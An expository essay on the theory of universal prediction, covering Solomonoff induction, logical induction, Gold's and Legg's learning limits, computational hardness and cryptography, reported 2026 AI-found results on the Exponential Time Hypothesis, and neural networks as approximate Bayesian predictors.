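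Anyone who wants a forecast has to stop the calculation at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction produces a sequence it fails to predict. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. He also doubts that Solomonoff's ideal gives researchers much guidance, because any computable predictor approximates it for some universal computer. He seems right that "approximate Solomonoff" is weak advice by itself, although researchers can still rank real predictors by their log loss.

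### A computable standard for logical uncertainty

Another response to these results is to require less of a predictor. A person can be unsure about something that follows from what they know, such as a distant digit of pi that nobody has calculated. Philosophers call this logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent it because it gives every theorem probability 1.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no computable assignment of probabilities to the sentences of arithmetic can obey the usual rules of probability and also give every theorem probability 1. If one existed, a program could go through the sentences in order and accept either each sentence or its negation, always keeping the joint probability of everything accepted above zero. The result would be a consistent list that settled every question in arithmetic,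 and Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce one. Mercier et al. say they are unsure how to define a computable probability function that learns logical facts.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) had already proposed a way for a program to do this. Its algorithm assigns a probability to every sentence of arithmetic and revises it over time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper by the same researchers, explains the idea as a stock market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 50 cents on a given day means the reasoner gives the sentence a 50% chance that day. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no fast program can earn unlimited profits by trading at these prices while risking only a limited sum.

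A market could trade shares in an endless series of claims, each stating that some distant digit of pi is 7. As far as anyone can tell, about one in ten is true. If the market kept pricing them at 15 cents, a trader could sell shares and gain an average of 5 cents on each, with no limit on the total. A logical inductor must therefore bring the price down to around 10 cents, and it does so long before it can calculate the digits.

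The algorithm avoids the theorem about arithmetic by allowing prices on any particular day to be inconsistent with each other. Putnam's argument still applies, for example to a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. At 40 cents the sentence is true and the price is too low, while at 60 cents it is false and the price is too high. Over a series of such sentences, the prices approach 50 cents. The market predicts these sentences no better than a coin flip would, but no trader can exploit this without limit, because the definition allows only strategies whose trades change smoothly with the price.

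So a computable reasoner can meet a demanding standard if it only has to avoid losing to opponents with much less computing power. But the guarantee applies only in the long run, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use in practice.

### When the evidence is one-sided

In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that some kinds of evidence are insufficient for any learner, however much computing power it has. He was interested in how children learn a language, since they hear many correct sentences but are rarely told which sentences would be wrong. Gold's learner receives an endless stream of examples that eventually includes every sentence of the language, and it guesses a grammar after each one. It succeeds if it eventually settles on a correct grammar, even if it never knows that it has.

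Suppose a learner must identify a language that contains either all strings of the letter *a* or only those up to some maximum length. A teacher repeats "a" until the learner guesses that the maximum is one. The teacher then adds "aa" until the learner guesses two, and so on. If the learner ever fails to make the expected guess, it has failed to learn that finite language. If it makes every expected guess, the stream eventually includes every string of *a*'s, so the infinite language is correct, but the learner has changed its guess infinitely many times.

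This depends on a teacher who orders the examples to mislead the learner. If the teacher also identified strings that are not in the language, a single such string would rule out the infinite language. Random examples help too. Suppose the source picks strings with equal probability from either a set of five or a set of ten that includes those five. If ten examples in a row come from the smaller set, they favour it by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to one. Gold's theorem is therefore weaker evidence against learning a language from text alone than it first seems.

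An agent can also make its own evidence one-sided, because it sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that this can make AIXI, the ideal agent built on Solomonoff's predictor, perform badly. In pure prediction, switching to a different universal computer adds at most a fixed number of errors, but AIXI has no such limit.

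A "dogmatic prior" can keep AIXI following almost any fixed policy, such as "always press button A". This prior gives most of its weight to a world that behaves normally until the agent departs from the policy, and then never gives any reward again. Suppose this punishing world has 99% of the weight, button A gives a reward of 0.1 per press, and button B would actually give 1, the maximum. AIXI expects at most 0.01 per press from B, so it presses A. Since A gives the same reward in the normal world and the punishing one, pressing it never changes the 99% weight, and AIXI never learns what reward B gives.

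In another example from Leike and Hutter, AIXI earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only one bit in three right, while random guessing would get half. The same results undermine the Legg-Hutter score. AIXI is certain to have the highest score only if the score uses the same universal computer as AIXI. Otherwise, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum, and for some choices of computer, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, adds a prior that stops AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, from acting at all.

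These priors look unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. We might require that the strange computer and an ordinary one can each imitate the other with a short program. That would not exclude the dogmatic prior, because the strange computer in an example like the one above needs only about seven extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. We would also still have to decide which computer is ordinary.

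The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than it calculates is best. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its weight, and acts for a while as if it were true. In the example, the agent would choose the normal world about once in a hundred tries, so it would soon discover button B. But if the punishing world were real, the agent would lose everything by pressing B once. Even after a breakthrough in prediction, a capable agent would therefore also need a reasonable prior and some way to decide which experiments are worth the risk.

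### How large a powerful predictor must be

Putnam's argument leaves open whether a short program could learn every *simple* pattern, which might be all that anyone needs. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proves that it could not, because a predictor that can learn every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of about n bits or more. This holds even though his predictors have unlimited time, memory and data, and count as learning a sequence if they eventually stop making mistakes.

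The proof follows from Putnam's construction. The program that generates the defeating sequence consists of the predictor plus instructions for reversing its answers. If those instructions take 200 bits, a predictor of 10,000 bits fails on some sequence with a complexity of at most 10,200 bits. By the same reasoning, a predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits must be longer than 999,800 bits.

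Legg also describes a predictor only slightly larger than this minimum. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side, waits until enough of them have printed the next symbol, and predicts the symbol printed by one that matches the data. Some programs will never print another symbol, so the predictor needs a built-in count of those that keep printing forever to determine how many to wait for. No general method can calculate this count, which takes about n bits to write down and accounts for almost all of the predictor's size.

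At first sight, the theorem makes a key insight seem unlikely, since a single idea ought to fit in a short program. Legg adds that beyond some level of complexity, probably around 1,000 bits, nobody can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level. He infers that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. If experiments tend to bring small gains, progress is more likely to be gradual. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the past decade's improvement in algorithmic efficiency (how little computation is needed to reach a fixed level of performance) to many incremental changes.

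A small learning program cannot get around the theorem by absorbing data and becoming large, as a neural network does in training. Legg measures the program before it sees any of the sequence, and he already allows it unlimited data from that sequence. A program that had first stored a library of other material would count as a larger predictor, and the theorem would allow it to do more. But ordinary text and video are unlikely to contain the count that Legg's construction needs.

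Another result in the same paper gives a better reply. Legg describes a single short predictor that learns every sequence whose first n symbols can be generated in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all large enough n. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, then predicts using the first program on its list that matches the data. A similar predictor works with functions that grow much faster than 2ⁿ. Sequences that require a large predictor therefore take so long to generate that no practical computer could produce them. The world seems unlikely to contain many such sequences, so the theorem does not rule out a key insight.

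The short predictor is far too slow to use, however. After only 100 symbols it would have to run about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs for about 2.5 × 10³⁰ steps each, or some 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps. Legg's proof sets a minimum for time as well as size, because the sequence that defeats a predictor takes only slightly longer to generate, symbol by symbol, than the predictor takes to run. A predictor must therefore take at least about as long to run as the slowest sequence it is meant to learn takes to generate. For most sequences of practical interest, that minimum is tiny compared with 10⁶⁰ steps, but the theorem does not determine how close to it a general method could come.

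## How much computation good induction needs, and whether a shortcut exists

Legg's short predictor is slow because it runs every program that might fit. A sudden breakthrough in machine reasoning would need a much faster way to find the good programs. Computer scientists have studied versions of this problem since the 1970s. Their theorems make it unlikely that one fast method works for all data, but they don't rule out a fast method suited to the data our world produces.

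### Trying every program

In 1973 Leonid Levin worked out how best to divide computing time among the programs. His method, Levin search, applies to any problem whose answers are easy to check, and it works in rounds. In round i it runs every program of up to i bits, giving a program of ℓ bits 2^(i−ℓ) steps, and checks their outputs. Each extra bit of length halves a program's time in each round, just as it halves the program's weight in Solomonoff's prior.

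If some program of ℓ bits finds the answer in t steps, Levin search finds an answer in roughly 2^ℓ × t steps. For a 20-bit program that takes 1,000 steps, this is about a billion steps, or around a second on an ordinary computer. For a 100-bit program that takes the same number of steps, it is about 10³³ steps. The factor 2^ℓ doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so in theory Levin search is as fast as the best possible method, up to a constant factor, but in practice that constant is too large unless the program is very short.

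Hutter used a similar search in AIXItl, his computable version of AIXI. It considers every program of up to l bits that takes at most t steps per decision. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward that will follow, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. A program with inflated estimates would always be chosen, so AIXItl first searches for mathematical proofs that a program never overestimates, and keeps only the programs for which it finds one. AIXItl does at least as well as any agent within those limits that has such a proof, but each decision takes about t × 2^l steps.

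Suppose a computer could test 10¹⁸ programs a second, which is about how many arithmetic operations the fastest supercomputers perform in that time. It would take about 40,000 years to try every program of 100 bits, which is only enough to store a dozen characters of text. Ten more bits would multiply the time by 1,024, to about 41 million years. A computer a thousand times faster could therefore reach programs only about ten bits longer in the same time. If brute force were the only method, exponential growth in computing power would bring slow, steady growth in the complexity of the rules that machines could find. Training a neural network avoids this search by adjusting one large program in small steps, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best program.

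### When learning a simple rule would break a code

We can find some kinds of rule without testing each hypothesis separately. For example, we can fit a straight line to data by solving two equations. But for other rules that look almost as simple, there seems to be no method as fast.

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, changes state according to a table, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. Two states are enough to check whether a string contains an even number of 1s. With ten states and two symbols there are about 10²³ possible machines, although many differ only in how the states are labeled. In 1978 Gold proved that finding the smallest automaton consistent with a list of accepted and rejected strings is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check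 quickly. Despite decades of work, nobody has found a fast way to solve such problems or proved that none exists (the P versus NP question). Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth later showed that the task remains NP-hard even if the learner may return an automaton whose number of states is the square or cube of the smallest possible number.

A learner that only has to predict correctly might express its rule as something other than an automaton. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant addressed this possibility in 1989 using the RSA encryption system. In RSA, the receiver publishes an exponent e and a number N, the product of two secret primes. The sender raises the message to the power e and keeps the remainder after dividing by N. The receiver has a secret exponent d that reverses the operation. For example, take N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. To send the message 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64, divides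 by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver computes 31⁷ and divides by 33, which leaves the original message, 4.

Anyone can make examples for a learner without knowing d. Encrypting 4 gives 31, which is labeled "even" because 4 is even, and encrypting 5 gives 26, which is labeled "odd". The rule that links each encrypted number to its label is short and never changes. But when N has hundreds of digits, a learner that could predict the labels of new encrypted numbers even slightly better than chance would let an attacker recover entire messages. Kearns and Valiant included some powers of the encrypted number in each example so that the rule could be written as a small logical formula. They concluded that a fast method for learning every small formula, or every small automaton, would break RSA, however the learner represented its rule.

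So a machine may be able to store a rule and apply it easily but have no feasible way to discover it from examples. More data does not help, because an attacker can already make as many examples as they like.

### A fast universal predictor and one-way functions

RSA is a special case of a more general connection between one-way functions and the difficulty of prediction. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert on typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes is thought to be one, because recovering the primes from their product seems to take far longer than multiplying them. Russell Impagliazzo and Levin proved in 1990 that if no one-way functions existed, a fast algorithm could predict data from any fast random process. On typical data, its forecasts would be almost as good as those of someone who knew the process.

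Their argument connects to Solomonoff's method through a function that takes a random program and a series of coin tosses, runs the program for a limited time, and returns the first n symbols it prints. This function is easy to compute. If we could also invert it, we could find a program and coin tosses that produce the observed data, then run the program slightly further to get the next symbol. Repeating this many times, with a representative choice of program each time, would give a probability for each symbol. This would in effect be Solomonoff's weighted vote with a time limit, without the need to try all the programs.

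Conversely, if one-way functions exist, we can use one to stretch a short random seed into a long string that no fast algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. If a generator with a 1,000-bit program and a 128-bit seed prints a million bits, Solomonoff's predictor would have a total log loss of at most about 1,128 bits. Any fast predictor would lose about a million bits, the same as guessing at random.

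Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima extended this connection to other kinds of learning in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023). Pessiland is Impagliazzo's name for a hypothetical world in which many problems are hard on average but one-way functions do not exist, so people have neither fast algorithms nor secure codes. Hirahara and Nanashima showed that its inhabitants could at least learn efficiently. Their algorithms can handle sources that change over time and come close to the best available rule when no rule fits perfectly. The computation needed still rises exponentially for data that no fast random process would be likely to produce.

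These results imply that a fast method for predicting every efficiently generated source would break all encryption that relies on hard computation, including the encryption that protects online banking. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no such method exists, and the most ambitious version of the key insight is impossible.

### Data from the natural world

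A machine does not have to predict every source to be generally intelligent. People learn languages and discover laws of physics even though they cannot break RSA by looking at encrypted messages. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and cryptographers design their sources to hide patterns. Most of the data a reasoner encounters may be much easier to predict.

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson considered a similar puzzle in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005). Finding the lowest-energy shape of a protein is NP-hard in standard models, yet real proteins fold quickly. His explanation is that evolution has favoured proteins that fold easily. A few, such as the prions that cause mad cow disease, do get stuck in the wrong shape.

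Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick argue in *Why Does Deep and Cheap Learning Work So Well?* (2017) that physics gives natural data a structure that neural networks can represent with few parameters. Physical influences are mostly local, and the same laws apply everywhere. For a picture of a million pixels, a model that allowed every pair of pixels to influence each other would need about 500 billion parameters. If only neighbouring pixels influence each other, it needs about two million. If that influence is also the same across the whole picture, it needs two, one for horizontal neighbours and one for vertical ones.

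Lin and his co-authors also noted that natural processes build complicated things in stages, which suits networks with many layers. They proved that multiplying 20 numbers to high accuracy takes about a million artificial neurons in a single layer, but only about 80 in several layers. However, their argument is mainly about which rules a network can represent. It does not show that training will find those rules, and in cases such as RSA it may not.

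Ordinary text also contains some passages that are hard to predict. A web page might print the product of two large primes, followed by the primes. The author could write it easily by choosing the primes first, but a predictor reading from left to right would have to factor the product to predict the primes. Yudkowsky has used a similar example about language models. Such pages are rare enough that failing on them would hardly affect a predictor's average log loss.

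The theorems don't seem to rule out a shortcut for natural data, but the success of people and neural networks doesn't show that there is one left to discover. A single idea might exploit most of the useful structure in such data if that structure comes from locality and a few similar principles, but not if each subject has its own regularities.

### The claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

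On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a different kind of shortcut, saying that an AI model had found a faster way to solve 3-SAT, a problem that many computer scientists thought they understood. The problem consists of n switches and a list of conditions. Each condition names three switch settings, at least one of which must hold, such as "A is on, or B is on, or C is off". The task is to find out whether some setting of all the switches satisfies every condition.

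Any problem whose answers are easy to check translates into 3-SAT, including the search for a short program that fits the data. Both new algorithms also count the solutions, which a weighted vote requires. Suppose we treat every string of 100 bits as a program and ignore any bits left over after the program ends. A 60-bit program then accounts for 2⁴⁰ strings and a 70-bit program for 2³⁰, so counting strings reproduces Solomonoff's weights. If we could quickly count the strings whose programs fit the data and then print a 1, we would have a time-limited version of his predictor.

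Trying every setting of n switches takes 2ⁿ attempts. The best earlier algorithm takes about 1.307ⁿ steps, which reduces the work for 100 switches from about 10³⁰ to about 4 × 10¹¹. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that, for some c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps. If ETH is true, researchers could still lower the base of 1.307, but not arbitrarily close to 1.

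Aaronson (2026), in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* and the accompanying blog posts, describes the reported running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). If this is written as bⁿ, the base b falls as n grows. With every constant set to 1 and natural logarithms, b would be 1.31 for a million switches, 1.21 for a trillion, and 1.07 for 10¹⁰⁰. It would fall extremely slowly, but it would eventually drop below any fixed number above 1, which would contradict the hypothesis.

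Complexity theorists have so far mostly accepted the result. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal research model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. The title's notation means the exponent grows more slowly than n. OpenAI dates its own discovery to the same day. Both companies released proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof himself but thought it safe to assume the hypothesis was false. He noted that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted simpler proofs.

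The independent review is unfinished. Its organisers are Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT, who had doubted the hypothesis for years. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, they warned that nobody should treat their participation as certification and asked OpenAI for all the raw data, which the company agreed to release. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports plans for a full, readable account of the proof and an online conference before the end of 2026. Williams told reporters he would have preferred academics, rather than OpenAI, to choose the reviewers.

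Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* still calls the refutation a claim and reports that the University of California San Diego described the examination as still in progress on 19 November. The article also mentions a 25 November preprint by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass that gives another argument against ETH. Even after a Lean check, people must confirm that the formal statement matches the intended one. But two companies and several outside researchers have produced proofs, so an error that would undo the refutation now seems unlikely.

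### How large a problem must be before the new algorithms win

With constants set to 1, exp(n/√log n) falls below 1.307ⁿ at about 1.1 million switches. This figure is only an illustration, and it depends heavily on leaving out a factor of log log n that appears in the exact exponent in both papers. People often omit that factor because it grows so slowly, but including it moves the crossing point to about 10²⁴² switches.

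The constants in the actual algorithms make matters much worse. Majdoddin worked them out in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), a preprint written with Anthropic's Claude models. He reports that, according to Anthropic's own paper, its method starts to beat trying every setting only at more than 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ conditions, for formulas with a limited number of conditions per switch. With as many conditions as switches, he puts the point at which it beats the best earlier algorithms at about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ conditions. For 3-SAT in general, he calculates that the number of switches needed would have more than 600 billion digits. By comparison, the observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. He estimates that OpenAI's algorithm needs even larger problems, and both companies' papers state that nobody should expect to run the methods.

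This is because Anthropic's algorithm divides the conditions into clusters and makes a table for each one. Clusters that share a switch must have the same setting for it, so the solutions correspond to combinations of table entries that pass all the tests for matching settings. The algorithm rewrites the tests as a sum of positive and negative terms, each of which takes little computation to evaluate if we merge the clusters in the right order. It then applies the same trick to the merged clusters.

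Each repetition multiplies the exponent by about 0.71 and squares the number of clusters required. Halving the exponent therefore takes two repetitions, which raise the required number of clusters to the fourth power. Starting from 1,000 clusters, one halving requires 10¹² clusters, a second 10⁴⁸, and a third 10¹⁹².

Impagliazzo told AFP, in an interview published by The Standard, that he expected improvements, as usually happens after a first breakthrough. Some came almost immediately. By 30 October, Majdoddin had reduced one of Anthropic's crossing points from 2³³⁸⁵⁸ conditions to about 2⁴²⁰. But he also argues that a practical method would need a further idea, not just better constants, and he identifies one place where it might be found. He defines a class of algorithms that includes Anthropic's and all the variations he constructed, and calculates that none of them could help with general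 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches. His analysis has had little time to attract scrutiny, and part of it rests on a simplified model of the running time.

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that most of the limits researchers had derived from ETH survive, with only slightly smaller exponents, under a weaker assumption from 1990 called the Satisfiability Hypothesis. This hypothesis rules out any algorithm whose exponent is the problem's length raised to a power below 1, such as 0.5 (the square root) or even 0.99. The new algorithms are consistent with it. For a million switches, n/√log n is about 270,000, whereas √n is 1,000.

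Aaronson reports that, in a similar result from the same month, Virginia Williams and Josh Alman used a crucial idea from an Anthropic model to solve a problem called 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps. The task is to find three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers, and researchers had conjectured for decades that no method could lower the exponent below 2. For a list of a million numbers, the improvement is about 1%, ignoring constants. A discovery can therefore abruptly overturn what theorists believe without noticeably changing what computers can do.

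### What the result means for codes and for induction

One-way functions could still exist. Their definition requires only that no algorithm can invert them on typical inputs in polynomial time, which means time bounded by some fixed power of the input length. The new running times grow much faster than any polynomial. Factoring algorithms with smaller exponents than these have existed for decades, and RSA has remained in use with longer keys.

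Translating a cipher into 3-SAT also makes the problem much larger. Suppose a cipher has a 128-bit key and takes 30,000 logical steps to compute. The translation needs roughly one switch for each step, because the conditions must ensure that every step is correct. With constants set to 1, the new algorithm would need about 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ operations to find the key, compared with about 3 × 10³⁸ for trying every key. Impagliazzo told AFP that the current result poses no security threat, though he thought later extensions might require stronger encryption. Aaronson has heard from unnamed sources that AI companies have begun testing whether their latest models can break important cryptographic methods. The answer would be directly relevant to whether fast universal prediction is possible.

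The same problem arises for induction. Suppose we are looking for a 100-bit program that fits 1,000 observations, and checking each observation takes 1,000 steps. The translation needs 100 switches for the program and about a million for the checking. Trying every program takes about 10³⁶ steps. The new algorithm, again with constants set to 1, would take about 10¹¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ steps, because it treats all million switches as possible independent choices, even though the program's 100 bits determine the rest. It would be faster than trying every program only if the program's bits made up nearly 40% of the switches.

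Encoding some other problems already adds enough variables to cancel the algorithms' gain. Fortnow's post in Computational Complexity explains that the algorithms give nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating it into 3-SAT takes too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes a case in which even a small increase in size cancels the gain. Some network problems require the chosen points to form one connected piece. A natural way to encode this is for each point to name a neighbour that leads back to a starting point. Among 1,000 points, each name takes about 10 bits, so 1,000 choices become about 10,000 variables. In general, the number of variables grows by a factor of log n, while the new algorithm reduces the exponent by only about √log n.

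When a problem translates compactly into 3-SAT, a faster algorithm for 3-SAT speeds up that problem too. *Cluster Editing* is the problem of adding or removing at most k links to turn a network into separate groups whose members are all linked to each other. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) proves that a faster algorithm for 3-SAT also gives a faster algorithm for this problem. An induction problem might benefit too, if the rule were large and each observation took very little work to check. But a method that reasons about the world has to consider rules with long consequences, which take a lot of work to check. According to Fortnow, faster algorithms of this kind for every problem with checkable answers would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. The October results are still far from that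 speed.

On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. If the proofs are correct, some polynomials that are easy to define have no efficient formula or sequence of additions and multiplications that computes them, which would be evidence against one kind of shortcut. Eurasia Review explains that the result would not settle P versus NP, because deciding whether a solution exists does not require computing such a polynomial. Root.cz, a Czech technology site, reports that OpenAI claimed the next day to have found the exact exponent for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). The claimed running time for two n-by-n matrices is about n^2.25, compared with n³ for the schoolbook method and about n^2.37 for the previous record. Both sets of results have Lean proofs, but Root.cz had found no full independent review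 of the VP and VNP proofs by human mathematicians. Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, so a practical method with the new exponent could greatly reduce the computing time needed to train them. The record methods of the past few decades have been too slow to use on matrices of any realistic size, and nobody has yet shown that this one is practical.

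## How neural networks approximate inductive inference

A neural network is a single large program whose output depends on a huge number of adjustable values, its parameters. It does not search through other programs for each prediction. During training, the network reads some data, gives a probability to each possible next symbol, and incurs log loss when the actual symbol appears. The training procedure then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. If the data come from many different sources, a network that gets close to the lowest possible log loss must predict much as a Bayesian would, even though nobody gave it a list of hypotheses or built in Bayes' rule.

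### Paying for the inference in advance

Suppose a neural network is trained to predict coin tosses. Each training sequence comes from one coin, drawn at random from a bag in which half the coins land heads 80% of the time and half land heads 20% of the time. The network is not told which kind was drawn. If the first toss is heads, the coin is four times as likely to be the 80% kind as the 20% kind, so the second toss is heads in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of these sequences. Average log loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the actual frequency. For the second toss in these sequences, a network that always predicted 50% would have a loss of 1 bit, while one that predicted 68% would average 0.90 bits. The best prediction for heads on the third toss is 76% after two heads and 50% after a head and a tail. Training pushes the network towards these probabilities, which are the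 ones Bayes' rule gives.

After training, the parameters stay fixed, but the network still adapts to each new coin because its forecast depends on the tosses it has read. Training does the heavy computation of working out how observations should change the forecast, and this happens only once. Each later forecast takes only a quick pass through the network. Researchers call this amortised inference because the initial computation is spread over every later use.

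The prior is how often each kind of source appears in the training data. If nine coins in ten favoured heads, the network would learn to start with a 74% probability of heads instead of 50%. Whoever assembles the data therefore sets the prior, even if unintentionally.

The theory assumes that the network is large enough to represent the best predictor and that training finds it. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, review experiments that test these assumptions on sources simple enough for an exact Bayesian calculation. Networks trained on coin tosses matched the exact forecasts on new coins, and their internal states corresponded to running counts of heads and tails. In a harder experiment, the coin's bias changed at unannounced moments, and the networks' total log loss over 256 tosses was within roughly a hundredth of a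 bit of the exact method's. A network trained on one pattern of changes did worse on another, as does the exact method designed for the first pattern, so the network had learned a prior from its data.

### Training on random programs

If the bag held programs instead of coins, and each program of ℓ bits was drawn with probability 2^−ℓ, the ideal result of training would be Solomonoff's predictor. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried this on a small scale in *Learning Universal Predictors*. They generated random programs in a tiny language with seven instructions, which move along a memory tape, change the number stored there, loop and print. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps and printed up to 256 symbols.

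Most random programs print something dull, so the researchers made some sequences of instructions more likely than others, which increased the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137. They proved that the ideal predictor stays universal after such a change, provided that every program keeps a nonzero probability and a mild technical condition holds.

They trained five types of network in three sizes, each on 64 million sequences. The transformer and the LSTM did best. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, can look back at every earlier symbol. The LSTM is an older design that carries a fixed amount of memory forward. They also trained networks on sequences in which the probability of the next bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits, and on 15 small tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

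For the first of these, the largest transformer and LSTM matched an exact Bayesian method. Nobody can calculate Solomonoff's forecasts for the random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated an upper bound on his predictor's log loss. They used the length of the program that had printed each sequence, after removing instructions that plainly did nothing. Every network's loss was below this bound, and larger networks generally did better. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a much shorter program might print the same sequence, in which case the ideal predictor's loss would also be far below the bound. Transformers trained only on random programs also did slightly better than chance on the 15 tasks, so some of what they learned was general.

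The networks failed most clearly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as any in training. The LSTMs got gradually worse, but the transformers failed badly, even on data for which the exact method works at any length. Genewein and colleagues suspect the cause is how transformers keep track of position, since training never included positions beyond 256.

This is consistent with the theorems showing that a fast universal predictor could break ciphers, because a short random program almost never implements a cipher.

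### From random programs to human text

In pretraining, developers train a language model mainly on human text. Genewein and colleagues argue that this also approximates universal prediction. Text and computer code come from a huge variety of processes, including grammar, arithmetic, legal argument and software, and a good predictor has to infer which of them produced a given passage. A predictor can stay universal under almost any weighting of programs, so a broad enough collection of human writing might serve as a lopsided but nearly universal prior. Unlike random programs, it would also give the most weight to things people care about.

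The theorem about weightings does not fully apply to transformers trained on human writing. It requires every program to have a nonzero probability, and the review acknowledges that no collection of human writing covers the output of every program. A transformer can also read only a limited amount of text at once. In the DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues say that adding planning to such a predictor could in principle produce a general agent, and that they know of no theoretical obstacle. They call these arguments "neither complete nor conclusive" and list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as weaknesses of today's models.

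The evidence at large scale is indirect. Models trained only on text can compress images and sound, so they must have learned some patterns that are not specific to language. Chess shows more clearly how much inference a network can learn through training. The review by Genewein and colleagues describes work in which researchers trained transformers on positions from 10 million games to reproduce the judgments of Stockfish, a program that looks many moves ahead. The largest transformer solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles without any search, although none had appeared in training. Its tournament rating was 2299, against 2711 for Stockfish with a twentieth of a second per move, so the usual rating formula predicts that it would score about one point in twelve against Stockfish. Roughly doubling the number of parameters, from 136 million to 270 million, had added only 40 rating points. The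 network therefore learned to reproduce much of Stockfish's calculation, but looking ahead still gave an advantage.

There is also direct evidence that language models are not exact Bayesians. With coin tosses, a Bayesian's forecasts can't drift in a direction the Bayesian could have predicted. After one head from the bag above, the forecast is 68%. It will rise to 76% if the next toss is heads and fall to 50% if it is tails, and the average of the two, weighted by their chances, is again 68%. The review reports that Falck and others tested language models for this property and found systematic violations. Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory guarantees Bayesian behaviour only for a perfectly trained network. That is correct, but it means we can't use the theory alone to work out how close any real model comes.

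### Learning from a prompt, and reasoning about it

A language model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning. Given "tar, rat; pool, loop; stressed", a good model continues with "desserts". On the Bayesian account, the examples increase the weight of sources in which the second word of each pair is the first one reversed, just as a head increases the weight of the 80% coin.

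In-context learning is a form of induction, but a transformer can do only limited calculation in a single pass because it has a fixed number of layers, each working on the output of the one before. A rule that takes 1,000 successive steps to apply may not fit into 100 layers. Some rules have shortcuts, though others may not. For example, Grau-Moya and colleagues cite a result that a transformer can follow a finite automaton through T symbols in a number of layers proportional to log T, so a string a thousand times longer needs only a few more layers. Reasoning models get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. Each step becomes part of the model's input, which allows a longer calculation than its layers could do in one pass.

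A model that reasons in this way can also propose a rule, check it against the examples, and try another if it fails. For the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 31, it might propose doubling, find that the last number does not fit, and try a rule from geometry. This is still a search, but training has made it much shorter. If the network proposes the right rule once in a thousand attempts, it will need about a thousand attempts on average, whereas blind search through 100-bit programs could take around 10³⁰. This advantage depends on the rule resembling something in the training data. If it resembles nothing there, the chance of proposing it on each attempt may be so small that the network does little better than blind search.

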